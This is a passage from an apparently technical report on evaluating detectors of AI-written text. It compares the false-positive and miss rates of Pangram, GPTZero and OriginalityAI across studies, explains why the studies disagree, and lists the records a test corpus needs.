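Nakajima and Mizuno avoid this problem by fixing the false positive rate instead of the score. They set each threshold to flag 1% of human abstracts from a pool of 30,925 papers that no detector trained on and no model rewrote. A detector they trained on rewrites by all 23 model versions then flagged 0.8% of the human abstracts in the test set. Its median miss rate across versions was 2.8%, but it missed 33.8% of the rewrites by Meta's Muse-Glimmer, the newest version.

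They also ran 23 detectors, each with its own 1% threshold, and flagged an abstract if any one of them did. This combination caught nearly all the rewrites but flagged 11.9% of the human abstracts, so anyone who combines detectors has to set the threshold for the combination as a whole.

The tester should also decide in advance which verdicts count as flags. Isley and colleagues tested Pangram and GPTZero on admissions essays written before ChatGPT, and found that both had much higher false positive rates when a "mixed" verdict counted as AI use.

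AUROC can't replace these two error rates, because a detector's performance at false positive rates below 1% contributes at most 0.01 to it. *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a detector with an AUROC of 0.89 that caught less than 20% of AI texts at a 1% false positive rate. *ARB* (2026), a benchmark of human texts and AI rewrites of them, reports the share caught at that rate as its main result and AUROC second.

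### Jabarian and Imas's test of commercial detectors

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, compared the commercial detectors Pangram, GPTZero and OriginalityAI with an open detector, a version of RoBERTa trained on GPT-2 output. The two University of Chicago economists declare no financial interest in the results. They collected 1,992 human texts from before 2020 and had GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each write a counterpart to every text. The corpus has no lightly edited human drafts.

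With a threshold of 0.5 for every detector, Pangram flagged none of the human texts, OriginalityAI 0.1%, GPTZero 0.7% and RoBERTa 95%. By the rule above, Pangram's true rate on this mix of texts could still be 0.15%. The commercial detectors missed these shares of the AI texts:

| Model | Pangram | GPTZero | OriginalityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.3% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.2% | 2.9% | 37.3% |
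| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.5% | 0.9% | 18.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.7% | 1.5% | 2.7% |

GPTZero missed less than Pangram for three of the four models, at the cost of more false alarms.

For results by genre, Jabarian and Imas chose the threshold that maximises the share of AI texts caught minus the share of human texts flagged. These are the false positive rates, from the shortest texts to the longest:

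| Genre | Human texts | Average words | Pangram | GPTZero | OriginalityAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 200 | 80 | 0.5% | 2.4% | 1.7% |
| Restaurant reviews | 100 | 133 | 0.8% | 1.0% | 2.2% |
| Blogs | 200 | 199 | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| News | 300 | 460 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| Résumés | 192 | 790 | 0% | 0% | 0.1% |
| Novels | 1,000 | 967 | 0% | 0.5% | 0.3% |

At these thresholds, Pangram missed at most 2% of any model's texts in any genre, GPTZero at most 7% and OriginalityAI at most 5%. These are best-case figures, because the economists fitted the thresholds to the test texts, separately for each genre. Pangram's threshold was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for novels.

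Half of the human texts are excerpts from novels, which are easy to classify, so any overall rate depends heavily on them. Some of the old novels have no full stops, which would help a detector tell them from a modern model's prose.

Results for texts of under 50 words are much less certain. Pangram missed 22% of the very short news texts by Claude Opus 4, but the published rates imply that this was only two texts out of nine. The true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 60%. One of the short samples printed in the paper is Claude Sonnet 4's refusal to write a joke, which is a poor test of a detector. This comparison leaves out OriginalityAI because it rejected some of these texts as too short.

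Jabarian and Imas also put the AI texts through StealthGPT, a humaniser. Pangram still missed no more than 5% in any genre, while GPTZero missed 26% to 77%, depending on the genre. Pangram cost the least per AI text caught, at 2.3 cents, compared with 4.2 for OriginalityAI and 5.7 for GPTZero.

**Policy caps** are the paper's most useful idea. An institution first decides the highest false positive rate it will accept. The tester then adjusts each detector's threshold to stay within that cap and compares how much AI text the detectors miss. This puts them on an equal footing even though their scores have different scales. The table gives the range over the four models:

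| Cap on false positives | Pangram misses | OriginalityAI misses | GPTZero misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.1–0.4% | 0.8–23.0% | 100% |
| 1% | 0.1–0.3% | 0.4–13.7% | 0.2–2.9% |

GPTZero falls from 100% to almost nothing because it gave about 14 of the human texts the same extreme scores as most of the AI texts. No threshold can exclude those 14 without excluding nearly all the AI text, so its false positive rate can be 0% or 0.7%, but no useful value in between.

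The corpus is too small to test the strictest cap in the paper, 0.01%. One flagged text in 1,992 is 0.05%, five times the cap, and the paper's table shows one for Pangram. The 0.5% cap allows about ten flags, which is enough for a rough test. But a threshold fitted to flag ten of these texts could flag about 0.25% to 0.9% of new ones. A second set of human texts would have shown whether Pangram stays within the cap.

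### Why later tests disagree

Independent tests from 2026 confirm Pangram's low false positive rate on old, published English, but some of them find that it misses far more AI text:

| Test | Human texts flagged | How models made the AI texts | AI texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | 0 of 1,992 | Passages to match human ones | 1.3–2.7%, depending on the model |
| Epoch AI | 0 of 495 | From a prompt of a few words | 0% |
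| Epoch AI | 0 of 495 | In imitation of five passages by one writer | 10% |
| Nakajima and Mizuno | 1 of 5,000 | Abstracts reduced to key points and written out again | 6.5–79.8%, depending on the model |

The way the AI texts were made explains much of the disagreement. Epoch AI used the same models and topics for both of its sets, so the rise from 0% to 10% must come mainly from the imitation. Genre also matters, since Pangram missed 25% of the imitations of scientific writing but only 1% of those of fiction. Yet scientific writing isn't always hard to detect. In the August 2026 study of abstracts, Pangram missed only 2.6% of those Gemini had written afresh from the article, compared with 35.6% of those it had refined.

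A detector's miss rate depends heavily on which model rewrote the text, even when the prompt is the same. Nakajima and Mizuno found that Pangram missed 6.5% of rewrites by GPT-5 and 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, a model that no 2025 test could have included. Pangram also missed 45.2% of all rewrites in the health sciences but 26.5% in the social sciences, so the mix of subjects in a corpus also affects the overall miss rate.

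A detector's false positive rate can also depend on the human texts in the corpus. Originality.ai flagged 10% of Epoch AI's human-written fiction passages as AI, but only 0.3% of Jabarian and Imas's novels. The novels date from before 2000, while Epoch AI used short fiction by authors with work online. The two tests also used different versions of the detector.

The tests also score the same verdict differently. Epoch AI counts "mixed" as a miss, and counting it as a catch would cut Pangram's miss rate from 10% to 6%. Nakajima and Mizuno count "AI-assisted" as a catch, so a strict rule can't explain their high miss rates. When edits are light, the result can depend entirely on the definition of AI text. One benchmark used by Desai and colleagues labels texts as AI prose after a model changed a median of 2% of the words. Pangram calls a text AI-assisted only above a minimum amount of editing,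 so Desai and colleagues left it out of that comparison. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026) finds that Pangram's false positive rate is high under some definitions of AI text, and recommends building and testing detectors for a particular use.

Jabarian and Imas's results are therefore good evidence about texts that 2025 models wrote from simple requests, but little evidence about a scientist's abstract that a 2026 model has rewritten.

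### What the documentation must record

Explaining these disagreements is possible only where the testers wrote down what they did. A corpus needs at least these records:

| Record | What others can check with it |
|---|---|
| Date of each human text, and the evidence for it | Whether a model could have helped, and how results vary by era |
| Exact model versions, and the dates of the requests | Which models the error rates cover |
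| Full prompts, system prompts and settings | Whether a text is AI-generated or AI-edited |
| Identifier of each source text, and its side of the split | Whether related texts leaked |
| Number of texts in each genre and era | How certain each rate is, and what it means for another mix |
| Licence of each source | Who may copy, share or train on the texts |
| Known gaps | Where the results don't apply |

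A missing or wrong prompt can leave the labels in doubt. Jabarian and Imas write that they asked models to keep the substance and structure of the human text, but the prompt in their appendix supplies only a topic and a length. Claude Opus 4's version of a news story about a failed bill gives the correct vote, 20 to 26, so the model must have received more than a short topic. Readers can't tell whether these texts are new compositions or close paraphrases, which were harder to detect in other tests.

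Nakajima and Mizuno give a fuller account. They list a fixed identifier for each model version and state that they discarded 47 of 92,000 requested rewrites as empty or cut short. They disclose that they left out Claude because of Anthropic's conditions on the use of its output, which is a serious gap in a study of how people use AI. They also report that they standardised the punctuation for their own detectors but sent Pangram the original texts. The human abstracts had straight quotation marks and many rewrites had curly ones, so Pangram could have used this difference to tell them apart, while their own detectors could not.

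If a licence forbids sharing a text, the corpus can include a hash, a short code calculated from the text's exact wording. Anyone who downloads the text elsewhere can then use the hash to check that they have the same version.

Test results need their own records, including the detector's version, the threshold and the score of every text. Nakajima and Mizuno tested Pangram 3.3.2 in September 2026, and its developer retired that version on 30 September. Nobody can repeat the test on that version now, but a later tester can use the saved scores to see which texts a newer version judges differently.
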